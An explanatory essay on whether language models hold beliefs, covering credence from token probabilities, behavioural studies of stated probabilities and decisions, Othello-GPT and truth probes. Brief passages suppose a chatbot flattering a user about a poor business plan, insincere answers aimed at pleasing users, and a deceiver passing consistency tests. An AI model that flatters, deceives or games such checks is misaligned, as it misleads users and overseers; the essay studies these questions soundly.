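# Whether AI systems have beliefs, and how the norms of truth and consistency apply to them

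## Belief, assertion and how a language model produces an answer

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models that their developers have trained further to hold a conversation. When a user asks a chatbot whether something is true, it answers in the same declarative sentences that people use to report their opinions. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether such a sentence ever expresses a belief of the model's. Millière and Buckner (2026) survey the positions in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Some writers treat talk of a model's beliefs as a category error, some allow it as a useful fiction, and some hold that it is often literally true. The dispute affects how to judge what models produce, because the usual criticisms of an opinion (that it is false, or that it conflicts with the person's other opinions) are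 criticisms of someone who believes it.

Suppose a user asks a model whether hot water can freeze faster than cold water, and the model answers "Yes". The next day, another user types the same question to the same model in a fresh conversation and gets "No". Mesut Cicek and his colleagues at Washington State University found this kind of inconsistency when they gave ChatGPT more than 700 hypotheses from scientific papers and asked ten times whether research had upheld each one. According to Washington State University's *AI gets a D*, ChatGPT was right 76.5% of the time in 2024 and 80% in 2025, but its answers were consistent across the ten prompts for only 73% of the statements. Cicek stressed in HealthDay's *AI gets a D when judging scientific medical claims* that the ten prompts were identical. Newer models may well be more consistent than the ones he tested.

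The two answers about water conflict as sentences, but they show a contradiction in what someone believes only if several other conditions hold. Both answers must express something the speaker takes to be true, not a guess or a line spoken in a role. They must also come from a single believer, since nobody contradicts himself when Anna says yes and Ben says no. That believer must hold both views at once; a woman who reads up on the physics and reverses her answer the next day has changed her mind. Finally, the answers must concern the same claim. The word "can" makes this uncertain, because one answer could be about what is possible under some conditions, however unusual, and the other about what is possible in an ordinary kitchen freezer.

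### Belief and its neighbours

In philosophy, to believe something is to take a proposition to be true. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, so "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same one. This sense of "belief" is broader than the everyday one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), it implies neither doubt nor reflection, so an ordinary adult believes that she has a head and that there is a mug on the desk, mostly without thinking about either.

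The easiest way to tell apart the attitudes and acts close to belief is to imagine different people saying the same sentence. For example, several people at a trial might say, "He was at home that night."

If a defendant's sister saw him somewhere and testifies that he was there, she both believes the claim and asserts it. To assert something is to claim that it is the case, and on one family of accounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, the speaker thereby takes on a commitment. Others may blame her if the claim is false, ask how she knows, and expect her not to contradict it later unless she retracts it. She would still have asserted it if she were lying, so people can assert what they don't believe. They can also hold beliefs they never assert, as when a Muscovite in 1937 thought Stalin's purges wrong but told no one.

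The defence lawyer then repeats the sentence in her plea. Her job is to argue from it whether or not she believes it. Her attitude is acceptance, which means treating a proposition as true for some purpose without having to believe it. Scientists do something similar when they base their research on a theory that they do not think is literally true. People can also believe something without accepting it. The philosopher Michael Bratman describes someone who believes that a ladder is stable but, because a fall would be so serious, will not act on that belief until he has tested the ladder.

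An actor who plays the lawyer in a television drama says the same words without asserting anything. The audience learns what the character claims, and nobody calls the actor a liar on finding out that the night described never happened. A guess, like an assertion, puts a proposition forward as true, but more weakly. A man who tells a friend "At home, I'd guess" is expected to do much less to defend his answer than if he had asserted it. A juror who has heard both sides and sided with neither suspends judgement. She has considered the question and withholds both belief and disbelief, whereas someone who has never heard of the case has no attitude to it at all.

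Philosophers use credence, or degree of belief, to describe how sure someone is of a proposition. It is a number from 0 (certain that the proposition is false) to 1 (certain that it is true), and the standard way to measure it is by bets. If someone thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed, she should pay up to 75 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if it is open and nothing otherwise, so her credence that it is open is 0.75.

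A well-known lottery example challenges the view that belief is just credence above some threshold. Someone with a ticket in a large fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose and still reasonably treat the matter as open. The same person believes that her son is at school, though her credence in that is well below 0.9999. So a high credence does not by itself establish belief, and suspending judgement is not the same as having a credence of 0.5. Philosophers still dispute whether belief or credence is more basic, or whether neither is.

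The water case also depends on the distinction between occurrent and dispositional belief. Harry thinks plaid ties are hideous. His belief is occurrent while he is thinking about it; the rest of the time, even when he is asleep, he has it only dispositionally, as a standing readiness to think and act that way. Dispositional beliefs do most of what people expect beliefs to do. Researchers generally take them to guide action and to serve as "fixed points in deliberation", in the phrase of the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. The two kinds can also diverge. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (Schwitzgebel, 2008) describes a person who sincerely says that the races are intellectually equal but often acts as if they were not. Schwitzgebel argues that this person's judgement in the moment diverges from the dispositional belief, which is itself somewhere between believing and not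 believing. A sincere statement is therefore evidence of a dispositional belief but does not guarantee one. The model's "Yes" on Monday and its "No" on Tuesday are both momentary events, and whether anything that lasts from one day to the next counts as a belief is a separate question.

### From question to answer

The part of a language model that lasts from one day to the next is a set of numbers called weights. The model is a neural network, made of simple computing units in layers, and the weights fix how strongly each unit acts on those in the next layer. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, put the number of weights in the hundreds of billions. Training sets them. The network estimates what comes next at each point in an enormous quantity of text, and an algorithm shifts the weights a little in whichever direction would have made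 the estimate better. The weights normally stay fixed once developers release a model, so people who use it on different days are using the same weights.

The context, which varies, is all the text the network receives as input: the question, any earlier exchanges in the conversation, and the reply so far. Software cuts this text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. From these the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Each probability is an estimate of how likely that token is to come next. A program then picks a token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. In Keeling and Street's example, the question is "Who directed Fight Club?" and the program may pick "David". It adds the word to the context, runs the network again, and this time perhaps picks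 "Fincher". A long answer takes hundreds of these steps.

Suppose that, ignoring all other tokens, the probabilities for the question about water are 70% for "Yes" and 30% for "No". The answers on Monday and Tuesday could then differ because of the random draw alone. Two users in separate conversations would get opposite answers with a probability of 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%, and ten identical prompts would produce ten identical answers less than 3% of the time. Even if "Yes" had a probability of 99%, roughly one in ten batches of ten prompts would contain a "No". Cicek's figure of 73% is therefore not so low, since reaching it would take very lopsided probabilities on most of the statements.

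The split also depends on temperature, a setting that users can often change. If x is a token's score and T is the temperature, the token's probability is e^(x/T) divided by the sum of the same expression over the whole vocabulary. The lower the temperature, the larger the ratio between two tokens' probabilities. A split of 70 to 30 at T = 1 becomes about 84 to 16 at T = 0.5 and about 60 to 40 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the model answers "Yes" practically every time, and the apparent inconsistency disappears even though the weights are the same.

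### Why 70% need not be a credence

Researchers sometimes treat a model's token probabilities as a measure of its confidence. On that reading, the model is 70% confident that hot water can freeze faster, and Tuesday's user happened to get the less likely answer. Keeling and Street, who work at Google Research, argue that nobody has yet justified this step, because credences attach to propositions and the network's probabilities attach to tokens.

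Keeling and Street consider a series of repairs, which a fuller set of invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose the probabilities are 50% for "Yes", 6% for "yes", 4% for "Absolutely", 25% for "No", 12% for "Probably" and 3% for assorted non-answer tokens. Looking only at "Yes" gives a credence of 0.5. That is arbitrary, since "yes" and "Absolutely" mean the same here, and adding them gives 0.6. But the affirmative and negative answers together come to only 85%, so the natural next step is to ignore everything else and divide 60 by 85, which brings the credence back to about 0.7. This discards "Probably", which is also a way of taking a stand on the question. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine a 12% probability of "probably" and a 70% probability of "yes" into one number. Even if some formula did, rewording the question ("Is it true that hot water can freeze faster than cold?")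 could still produce different probabilities for the same proposition.

Another difficulty is that the spread of a model's answers depends on temperature, a setting the user can change. If the model has a credence about water, it is presumably stored in the weights, and changing a setting should not strengthen it. Keeling and Street grant that the temperature used in training (typically 1) is less arbitrary than other values, but they find no positive reason to think that the spread of answers at that temperature tracks a credence.

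If the 70% is a credence, the behaviour is also odd, because sampling is a way to produce varied text and would be a poor policy for reporting an opinion. A person who is 70% sure that the answer is yes, and who wants to be right, says yes every time and expects to be right 70% of the time. If she instead chose at random, with a 70% chance of saying yes and a 30% chance of saying no, she should expect to be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

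The probability may have little to do with water. A network that has learned to predict text should give "flat" a high probability when the context is a flat-earth pamphlet, because that word is likely to come next in such a pamphlet. Part of the 70% could also come from a general tendency to agree. In Cicek's tests, ChatGPT correctly identified false hypotheses only 16.4% of the time.

These arguments concern a method of measurement, so a model may still have credences that its token probabilities don't reveal. Keeling and Street themselves think it plausible that such credences exist, though the evidence so far is inconclusive. The mechanism of next-token prediction doesn't rule out beliefs either. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that predicting tokens is all a model does because its training began with next-token prediction. A system's training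 goal doesn't fully describe what the system does, and chatbots are also trained on goals other than next-token prediction.

### What developers and users add

The first stage of training produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not follow instructions reliably. In post-training, developers make it into something people can talk to by training it further on examples of good replies, and then on people's rankings of its answers, to favour replies that are helpful, honest and harmless. A developer, or a company using the model, can place instructions, called a system prompt, at the start of the context, before the user's first message. Together, training and context give the model a persona, a character such as a patient assistant or, if a user asks for it, a Victorian cook. The cook's "No" might be no more an assertion by the model than the television lawyer's speech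 is an assertion by the actor.

Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and this changes what the 70% could refer to. The model samples each token of this reasoning too, so the draft may focus on evaporation on Monday and on the extra heat that hot water has to lose on Tuesday. Suppose that seven drafts in ten favour "Yes". By the time the model answers, the draft is part of its context, and the matching word may have a probability of 99%, for "Yes" on Monday and for "No" on Tuesday. Someone who took the final token's probability as the model's credence would conclude that it was nearly certain of opposite answers on the two days. The draft is also not a transparent record of why the model gave its answer. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the logical validity of such reasoning can be surprisingly unrelated to whether the final answer is correct.

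The water case raises three questions, and answering one does not settle the others. The first is whether there is a belief behind either reply. That depends partly on what a belief is, since some philosophers look for a pattern in behaviour and others for a state inside the system. The second is what holds the belief, if there is one. The trained network, the single conversation and the persona are all candidates. If each conversation has its own believer, Monday's answer and Tuesday's are no more inconsistent than Anna's and Ben's. The third is which norms apply to the believer: whether a belief of this kind is correct only if it is true, and whether it has to be consistent with the believer's other beliefs.

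## Belief judged by behaviour

One way to find out whether a model believes that hot water can freeze faster than cold is to look at everything it says and does about freezing water. Many philosophers think that believing something consists in speaking, acting and reasoning in a certain pattern, so anything that shows the pattern has the belief, whether neurons or computer chips produce it. If they are right, experiments on a model's behaviour can largely settle what it believes.

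### Dispositions and belief*

Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert's brain causes her outgoing behaviour and feelings, but she is an extravert because she tends to act and feel that way. A creature with a very different brain and the same tendencies would be just as extraverted. A man who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous tends to say so if asked, refuses to wear them, winces when he sees them and thinks a little less of a friend who buys a pair. For Schwitzgebel, having the belief is nothing more than having tendencies like these. They hold only if nothing interferes (he may keep quiet to spare the friend's feelings), and nobody could list them all.

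This view is a kind of dispositionalism, the position that to believe something is to have the right dispositions. Schwitzgebel's version counts dispositions to behave, to draw conclusions and to have conscious experiences, such as a feeling of revulsion. He gives a practical argument for ignoring the internal structure behind them. Two friends, Trina and Jordan, might share all these dispositions even though Jordan's mind has a completely different internal structure. If philosophers insisted that Trina believes things and Jordan merely "schmelieves" them, people would soon want a word for what the two have in common, and would use it nearly all the time. Schwitzgebel thinks "believe" already is that word. His argument works if people talk about beliefs mainly to understand and anticipate one another. It has less force for a psychologist who wants to know what mechanism produces the dispositions.

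Someone who has only some of the dispositions is an in-between case, and on this account there is no hidden fact about whether that person really believes. Conscious experience is part of the pattern, so an AI system without any would be at best an in-between believer, however well it behaved. Schwitzgebel expects experts to disagree for a long time about which systems are conscious. He therefore introduces "belief*", which requires the dispositions to behave and to draw conclusions but makes no commitment about consciousness.

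A language model has a belief* that p if it meets roughly five conditions. It consistently affirms p when asked. It often says p, or things that fit with p, when p bears on another question. It rarely denies p or claims not to know. It draws the obvious conclusions from p and its other beliefs*. These patterns stay fairly stable unless evidence against p turns up. The model that sometimes answers "Yes" and sometimes "No" about the water fails the first condition for both answers. It could still have a belief* that the effect is disputed, if it reliably says so.

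Schwitzgebel thought that the models of early 2025 often failed his standard. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet in March 2025 which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron, listed iron as number 26 and cobalt as number 27, and then concluded that the answer was cobalt. He was more willing to credit such models with the belief* that Paris is the capital of France, because they handled common knowledge very consistently. These few informal trials are weak evidence about current systems, because developers have since replaced the models several times. His standard is also deliberately loose. People contradict themselves too, and he asks only that the pattern of behaviour be good enough for the purpose at hand.

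### Beliefs as part of an interpretation

A single belief predicts very little. If a nursing robot believes the pills are in the second drawer, it will go to that drawer only if it is trying to fetch them. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, the philosophers most closely associated with interpretationism, made this central to their accounts. As *AI Wellbeing* explains, they held that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that can be understood as rational given those beliefs and desires. An interpreter attributes the whole set of beliefs and desires together and asks what someone with those beliefs would do to get what she wants. In Dennett's version, any system whose behaviour this method predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

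Dispositionalists and interpretationists often agree about cases, but interpretationists put more weight on how an attribution ties many actions together. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) gives the example of an AI agent that spends its day in conversations, after which a party gradually takes shape. The conversations seem unrelated until an observer attributes to the agent the goal of holding a party, which explains why each took place and lets the observer guess what the agent will do next.

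The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply this view to ChatGPT. On their definition, a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. The definition sets no conditions on the system's internal workings. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) stress that interpretationism does not require consciousness, intelligence, or a particular internal state for each belief. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) ask separately whether ChatGPT has internal representations and whether it has dispositions to act. They are more confident that it has the representations, because a model's behaviour might be too disorganised for any set of beliefs and desires to predict it.

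Several different sets of beliefs and desires can also fit the same behaviour. Suppose a chatbot tells a man that his poor business plan is excellent. It may want to inform him and believe that the plan is excellent, or it may want to please him and believe that the plan is poor. Both interpretations predict the reply. An observer could distinguish them by asking the chatbot to advise an investor about the same plan, or by telling it that the man wants harsh criticism. A single answer is therefore almost no evidence of a belief, and an interpretationist needs to see a good deal of varied behaviour before attributing one.

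On this account, a partial believer is a system whose behaviour the best interpretation predicts only moderately well, or only on some subjects. "Sufficiently well" has no exact cut-off. According to *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026), Dennett held that attributions of belief succeed because they pick out "real patterns", which someone who described the system only in physical terms would miss. He denied that belief is just a convenience for the observer, though the lack of a cut-off can make it look like one.

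Readers who accept the pattern but not the theory can use the more cautious term "quasi-belief". David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describes language models as having quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon 2025) reports that Chalmers defines quasi-belief as interpretationists define belief, but presents the definition as the meaning of a new term, not as a theory of belief. One can say that Claude quasi-believes that animal welfare is important without deciding whether it believes this. A model can have quasi-beliefs on the subjects where it behaves consistently and lack them elsewhere. The term is useful because researchers who disagree about belief can agree on the experiments. It does not settle their disagreement, and anyone who wants to criticise a model for believing something false still has to show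 that the criticism applies to quasi-beliefs.

### One number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), the economist Alex Smolin and the machine-learning researcher Bryan Wilder turned the interpretationist definition into a measurement. They described a situation to a model, asked about it in 16 different ways, and checked whether they could predict some of the answers from the others. If a model acts on an estimate of how likely something is, a single number representing that estimate should be enough to reconstruct all its answers. No single number will be enough if the answers depend mostly on the wording of the questions.

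The study used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical domain, each case was a patient from a United States health survey, described by a dozen facts such as age, diabetes and salt intake, and the model had to judge whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the social domain, each case was a moment in a game of Werewolf, where players with hidden roles try to work out who the werewolves are and vote them out. The model saw what one player knew and had to judge whether another player was a werewolf. In the scientific domain, the model read two versions of a survey experiment and had to judge whether the average response would be higher in version A than in version B.

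Three of the 16 prompts asked how likely the event was, one as a number between 0 and 1, one on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one as a choice among five ranges. The other 13 asked the model to choose between two decisions, such as whether or not to screen the patient. One of these let the model choose its own standard. The remaining 12 came in four sets of three, and the prompts in each set should all get the same answer.

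One set from the kidney cases has three prompts. The first tells the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%. The second offers a bet that gains 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. In the third, failing to screen a sick patient is twice as bad as screening a healthy one. If p is the probability of disease, the average gain from the bet is 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, which is positive when p is above 1/3. In the third prompt, the average loss is 2p without screening and 1 − p with it, so screening is better when p is above 1/3. If p is 0.4, the bet gains 0.2 points on average and screening reduces the average loss from 0.8 to 0.6, so anyone who cares only about averages would say yes to all three prompts. If p is 0.25, they would say no to all three. The other sets work the same way with thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

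Smolin and Wilder's statistical model assigns each case a hidden number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the language model's degree of belief. For each two-way decision, it gives the probability q of answering yes by this formula:

ln(q / (1 − q)) = α + β × ln(z / (1 − z)), where β is greater than 0.

The fraction z / (1 − z) expresses z as odds, so z = 0.5 gives odds of 1 and z = 0.2 gives odds of 0.25. α and β depend only on the prompt, and z depends only on the case. Because β is positive, a higher z always makes a yes more likely. The ratio −α/β determines the threshold, the value of z at which yes and no are equally likely, and β determines how sharply the probability of a yes rises around it. For example, with a threshold of 1/3 and a β of 1, the model says yes 67% of the time when z is 0.5 and 33% when z is 0.2. With the same threshold and a β of 4, the figures are 94% and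 6%.

In the statistical model, replies to prompts that ask for a numerical probability scatter around z itself, which ties z to the ordinary probability scale. The model also treats the 16 answers as independent once z is fixed, so z has to account for everything they have in common. The test needs these restrictions because, if each prompt could have any rule for turning z into an answer, a single number could encode any behaviour, however incoherent.

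The researchers estimated the parameters on most of the cases and tested them on the rest. For each test case, they worked out z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then worked out z from the decisions and predicted the likelihood answers. They scored the predictions partly by concordance. For a screening decision, this is the chance that the prediction ranks a patient the model would screen above one it would not. Guessing scores 0.5. The most capable of the nine language models reached about 0.8 to 0.95 in all three domains, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90% of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower, roughly in line with their general capability. The weaker models' answers rose only loosely with z, whereas the strongest models switched from no to yes close to a threshold. Adding another hidden number or a more flexible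 curve made no detectable difference.

Smolin and Wilder also tested whether the statistical model had simply learned patterns specific to each prompt. They replaced the separate rules with one rule for all the matched prompts, which compares z with the threshold that the instructions imply. They fitted this rule on two wordings and predicted choices under the third, did the same with the three domains, and then held out a wording and a domain together. The predictions remained highly accurate for the best AI models but deteriorated for weaker ones. This is the most impressive result in the paper, because an observer who knew how an AI model chose in Werewolf games and survey forecasts could predict its choices about kidney patients, even with new wording.

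Weaker models gave different answers to prompts that ought to be equivalent. They often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make the same choice under another wording. For example, a model might switch at 0.3 when the prompt states a threshold and at 0.45 when it offers a bet (the figures are invented). For a patient with a z of 0.4, it would usually recommend screening but turn down the bet. Both replies rest on the same estimate of how ill the patient is, even though they seem to contradict each other. Smolin and Wilder conclude that even these models have something like degrees of belief, though perhaps not in the form of probabilities. They also decline to call the difference irrational, since a dislike of risk could explain the caution about bets. The effect largely disappeared in the strongest models.

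For the best models, the answer to one question, how probable the event is, had over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. This partly answers Keeling and Street's complaint that nobody had justified reading a model's confidence from its token probabilities. Here the probability comes from the model's written answer, given after some reasoning, and trusting it is justified because it predicts the model's decisions elsewhere.

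### Whether decisions follow the stated probability

Seven months earlier, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), a team that also included Wilder, had tested stated probabilities more strictly in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They gave four language models four diagnostic tasks: heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. For each patient, they asked the model for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

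Their main test checks whether the stated probability includes all the information a model uses to make its decision. If a model gives 30% for each of a hundred patients but diagnoses only some of them, and those patients turn out to be ill more often than the others, it must have used information that the 30% did not include. All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, by varying amounts. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the researchers' error in predicting who was ill by about 5 or 6% on average for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 at two reasoning settings, with wide margins of error, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

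They also checked whether, as a model's stated probability of illness rose, its decisions shifted towards the choices that are better if the patient is ill. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly showed this shift, six were compatible with it, and one (Llama on fever) went the wrong way. Doing well on these tests did not guarantee that a model's probabilities obeyed the rules of probability theory.

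The two studies seem to disagree about whether a stated probability is a good guide, partly because they apply different standards. The earlier test detects any shortfall, while the later one measures how much a single number can predict. The studies also used different language models, and Smolin and Wilder's strongest were from the newer GPT-5.6 family. Random variation probably matters too. If a model's reports vary randomly around a steady estimate, a decision based on that estimate will carry some information that a single report lacks, and the model will fail Yamin and colleagues' test even though its estimate is coherent. Smolin and Wilder's method allows for this variation. When they repeated the test with the inferred z in place of the stated number, the leftover information averaged below 5% in relative terms for highly capable models.

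Yamin and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about what an agent wants, their two tests are all an outside observer can check in a decision task of this kind. This limits both studies. If an agent passes, its behaviour exactly matches that of some nearly rational decision-maker who really holds the stated probability. The researchers describe passing as closer to failing to refute the report than to proving it, and note that a sophisticated deceiver could pass.

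### From prediction to belief

Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. The classic argument for the sceptic's side is a thought experiment that the philosopher Ned Block published in 1981. Programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour, always giving one of the speakers the same personality, and store them all in a machine. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the user replies, it finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. For an hour it talks as sensibly as a person does. Block concluded that the machine has the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking. He was arguing against the idea that intelligence is a capacity for sensible conversation, but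 the example works equally well against the idea that belief is a pattern in behaviour. The machine answers questions about Paris correctly and consistently, and draws the right conclusions, although it only matches strings.

An interpretationist can accept that the machine has beliefs. Schwitzgebel points out that, on Dennett's and Davidson's views, even a creature of solid balsa wood would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it would always act exactly like someone who does. Shevlin quotes Dennett as willing to give up "a few recalcitrant intuitions" for a general theory. This reply is consistent, though many people are unwilling to give up those intuitions.

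Another reply is that nobody could build the machine. Even if users could choose among only 1,000 possible messages each time, a conversation with 30 of their messages could go in 10^90 ways, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Any real system that converses this well must therefore use a more compact method than looking up answers. That is a good reason not to worry that language models are Block machines, but it changes the theory. Behaviour now counts as evidence of the right kind of internal process, which concedes that the process matters. A strict interpretationist, who holds that the pattern of behaviour is the belief, can't make that concession and has to accept the machine as a believer.

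A spreadsheet could assign points for a patient's age, diabetes and blood pressure, convert the total into a probability of kidney disease, and apply each of Smolin and Wilder's instructions to that probability. A single number would then predict its answers almost perfectly, making it more predictable in the medical domain than the best language models. Yet hardly anyone would say that the spreadsheet believes the patient is ill. High concordance in one domain therefore cannot be enough for belief, unless one is as liberal as Dennett, who attributed beliefs to a chess computer.

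Shevlin offers a way to resist the comparison. The chess computer's "beliefs" concern only chess and can be used for nothing else, whereas a language model has belief-like states about almost everything people write about and can combine them to reach new conclusions. He suggests treating belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions, such as how well a state responds to evidence and how freely it combines with others. A language model would then have beliefs to a far greater degree than a spreadsheet, but would still differ from a person, who feels anguish at giving up a cherished conviction. This seems the most sensible reading of the experiments. It also makes the result on unfamiliar domains more important than the high scores within each domain, because a device built only for questions about kidneys would not work on questions about werewolves.

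### What one-off decisions leave out

Each answer in Smolin and Wilder's main experiment was a reply to a fresh prompt that contained the full description of the case. The model reasoned about the patient from the beginning 16 times, and it may have reached similar estimates because it had the same facts each time. Similarly, someone who has never considered whether her garden wall has more than 40 bricks will say yes whenever she is asked, because she can see the wall. Philosophers disagree about whether she believed it all along or was only ready to form the belief. Agreement among the 16 answers is compatible with both descriptions. In a further experiment, the same researchers found that the inferred number also varied with the reasoning that a model happened to write.

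The decisions also leave the content of the belief uncertain. All the prompts about a patient concerned kidney disease, so a model that confused having kidney disease with being in poor general health could produce the same pattern. Questions about the patient's heart and lungs would help to distinguish the two. Belief* also requires the model to combine one belief* with others. If it believes* that a patient has kidney disease, and that people with kidney disease should avoid ibuprofen, it should object when the patient asks for some for his back. A yes-or-no decision about screening does not test this, or whether the model would keep to its estimate through a long task in which its earlier choices had consequences. Smolin and Wilder name work beyond single-shot decisions as an important next step.

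Even a perfect result would show only the model's degrees of belief, and a high credence need not amount to belief, as in the lottery example. A z of 0.97 for kidney disease predicts how the model will bet and what risks it will recommend. To show that the model also believes the patient is ill, researchers would have to check whether it relies on that answer, for instance by planning treatment without ordering another test.

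## Belief as an internal representation

Representationalism, which the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske defended, is the view that to believe something is to have an inner state with a certain content and causal role. Ned Block's machine converses by looking up stored conversations. It answers questions about Paris correctly, but for a representationalist it has no beliefs about the city because nothing inside it stands for Paris.

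The content of a state is what the state represents, and it determines whether the state is true or false. The causal role of a state is what causes it and what it causes. A woman who believes that the chemist's is open and a woman who only hopes so have states with the same content but different causal roles. The woman who believes it goes straight there with her prescription, while the woman who hopes so might only ring to ask. If both learn that the shop closed at noon, the first should stop believing that it is open, while the second's hope may turn into disappointment.

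In a language model, the obvious candidates for such states are activations, the numbers that the network's units produce while it processes a text. Unlike the weights, activations differ from one text to the next. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model's dispositional representations are stored in its weights and its occurrent ones are activations. A standing view about hot water would therefore be somewhere in the weights, and researchers could detect it in the activations when someone asks the model about it.

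### What makes a state represent something

Smoke carries information about fire because fire is likely where there is smoke. According to informational theories, inner states represent the world in a similar way. On Dretske's strict definition, a state carries the information that p if, under suitable background conditions, the probability of p given the state is 1. Other philosophers require only that the state make p more probable.

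Goldstein and Levinstein apply this to Othello-GPT, a language model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Players put black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. The model received only strings such as "F5 D6 C3", without the rules or a picture of the board, but it learned to predict mostly legal moves. The researchers then trained a second, much smaller program to tell from the model's activations alone whether each square was black, white or empty. Its error rate was 1.7%, so the activations carried information about the board.

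But the list of moves also carries complete information about the board, since anyone who knows the rules can work out the position from it. The small program might have worked out the position from a record of the moves in the activations, while Othello-GPT itself had no representation of the board. Fodor's causal theory deals with this by requiring that a representation also affect what the system does. When the researchers changed the activations so that they stood for a different position, the model's predicted moves changed to suit it.

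Fodor also required that representations affect behaviour roughly as beliefs do in ordinary reasoning. The evidence on this point is mixed. Othello-GPT did equally well on games that began with an opening move missing from its training data, which suggests that it had learned something general. Later work suggests that it chooses moves partly by applying thousands of narrow rules, which looks less like reasoning from a representation of the board.

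According to structural theories, representations work like maps, in which the distances between symbols correspond to the distances between places. GPT-3, an early model trained only on text, seems to have had a map of this kind for colours. Given a few examples pairing the names of reddish colours with their numerical codes, it could work out the codes for blues. But structure alone does not determine what a map represents, because a map of one island would fit any other island of the same shape.

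According to teleosemantic theories, what a state represents depends on its history. Toads have states that respond to small, dark, moving things, and evolution preserved these states because they helped toads catch flies. So the states represent such things because their function is to respond to them. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training does for a language model what evolution does for toads, since it keeps the weights that reduce the model's errors. They see no reason why it should matter that mutations are random and training adjustments are not.

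This is the least convincing part of Goldstein and Levinstein's case. The first stage of training rewards a network for predicting text, and what people write about hot water can differ from what hot water does. A state that survived because it predicts text might have the function of representing what people write. They answer that representing the world is often a good way to predict text about it, such as a physics textbook. That is plausible for topics that most authors get right, but less so for popular misconceptions.

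They conclude that there is strong evidence that language models represent the world, though the conditions for representation can be met to different degrees, and even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them slightly. They do not conclude that the models have beliefs, because a belief must also dispose its holder to act. Agents that write software provide the best evidence of such dispositions, because they break a large task into steps, run tests and change their plans when something fails. But their goals come from a user's instructions, and their habits are a patchwork shaped by training and prompts.

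Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious difficulty. If a small change in wording changes what a model does, its behaviour is hard to explain by any steady set of beliefs and goals. In reply, they suggest that each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs, or that a single agent might say whatever serves a steady goal, such as pleasing the user. In the second case, changeable answers would be a sign of insincerity, and the model could have stable beliefs that it doesn't report. They leave the question open. The difficulty affects representationalists too, since a state that guides a model's answer under one wording but has no effect under another hardly plays the role of a belief.

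### Reading truth from activations

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose looking for an internal representation of truth, meaning a mechanism that marks a sentence as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and that the model uses to work out what to write. They look inside the model partly because the usual ways of finding out what people believe seemed unpromising. An economist can pay people according to the accuracy of their forecasts, but a model can't receive money and may not care about it. Smolin and Wilder's later success in predicting models' bets suggests that behaviour is more informative than Herrmann and Levinstein thought. Internal evidence would still be valuable to a user who wants to know, for example, whether the reasons a model gives for rejecting a job applicant are its real ones.

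The standard tool is a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. To train one for truth, researchers collect sentences they already know to be true or false, such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" and "Russia is smaller than Hungary". They run each sentence through the model and record the activations at one layer, often those for the last token. Each record is a list of numbers, h, which may be thousands long. The probe receives only this list, not the sentence.

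A linear probe multiplies each number in h by a weight of its own, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w is the list of the probe's weights, and w·h is the sum of each weight multiplied by the corresponding entry of h. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities are as close as possible to 1 for the true sentences and 0 for the false ones. The researchers then test the probe on new sentences.

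Suppose h contained only two numbers, and training produced w = (1.5, −1) and b = −0.5. A sentence with the activations (2, 1) would get a total of 1.5 and a probability of 82%. A sentence with (0.5, 1.5) would get −1.25 and 22%. The weights also define a direction in the space of possible activations, the one along which moving h raises the total fastest. If the probe works, researchers call this a truth direction.

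A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about truth, but the model might not use it. Steering tests whether it does. While the model is processing a sentence, researchers add a multiple of w to the activations and let the remaining layers run as usual. In the example, adding w once to (0.5, 1.5) gives (2, 0.5), and the probe's reading rises from 22% to 88%. That rise follows from arithmetic alone, so the evidence that the model uses the information would be a change in its answer.

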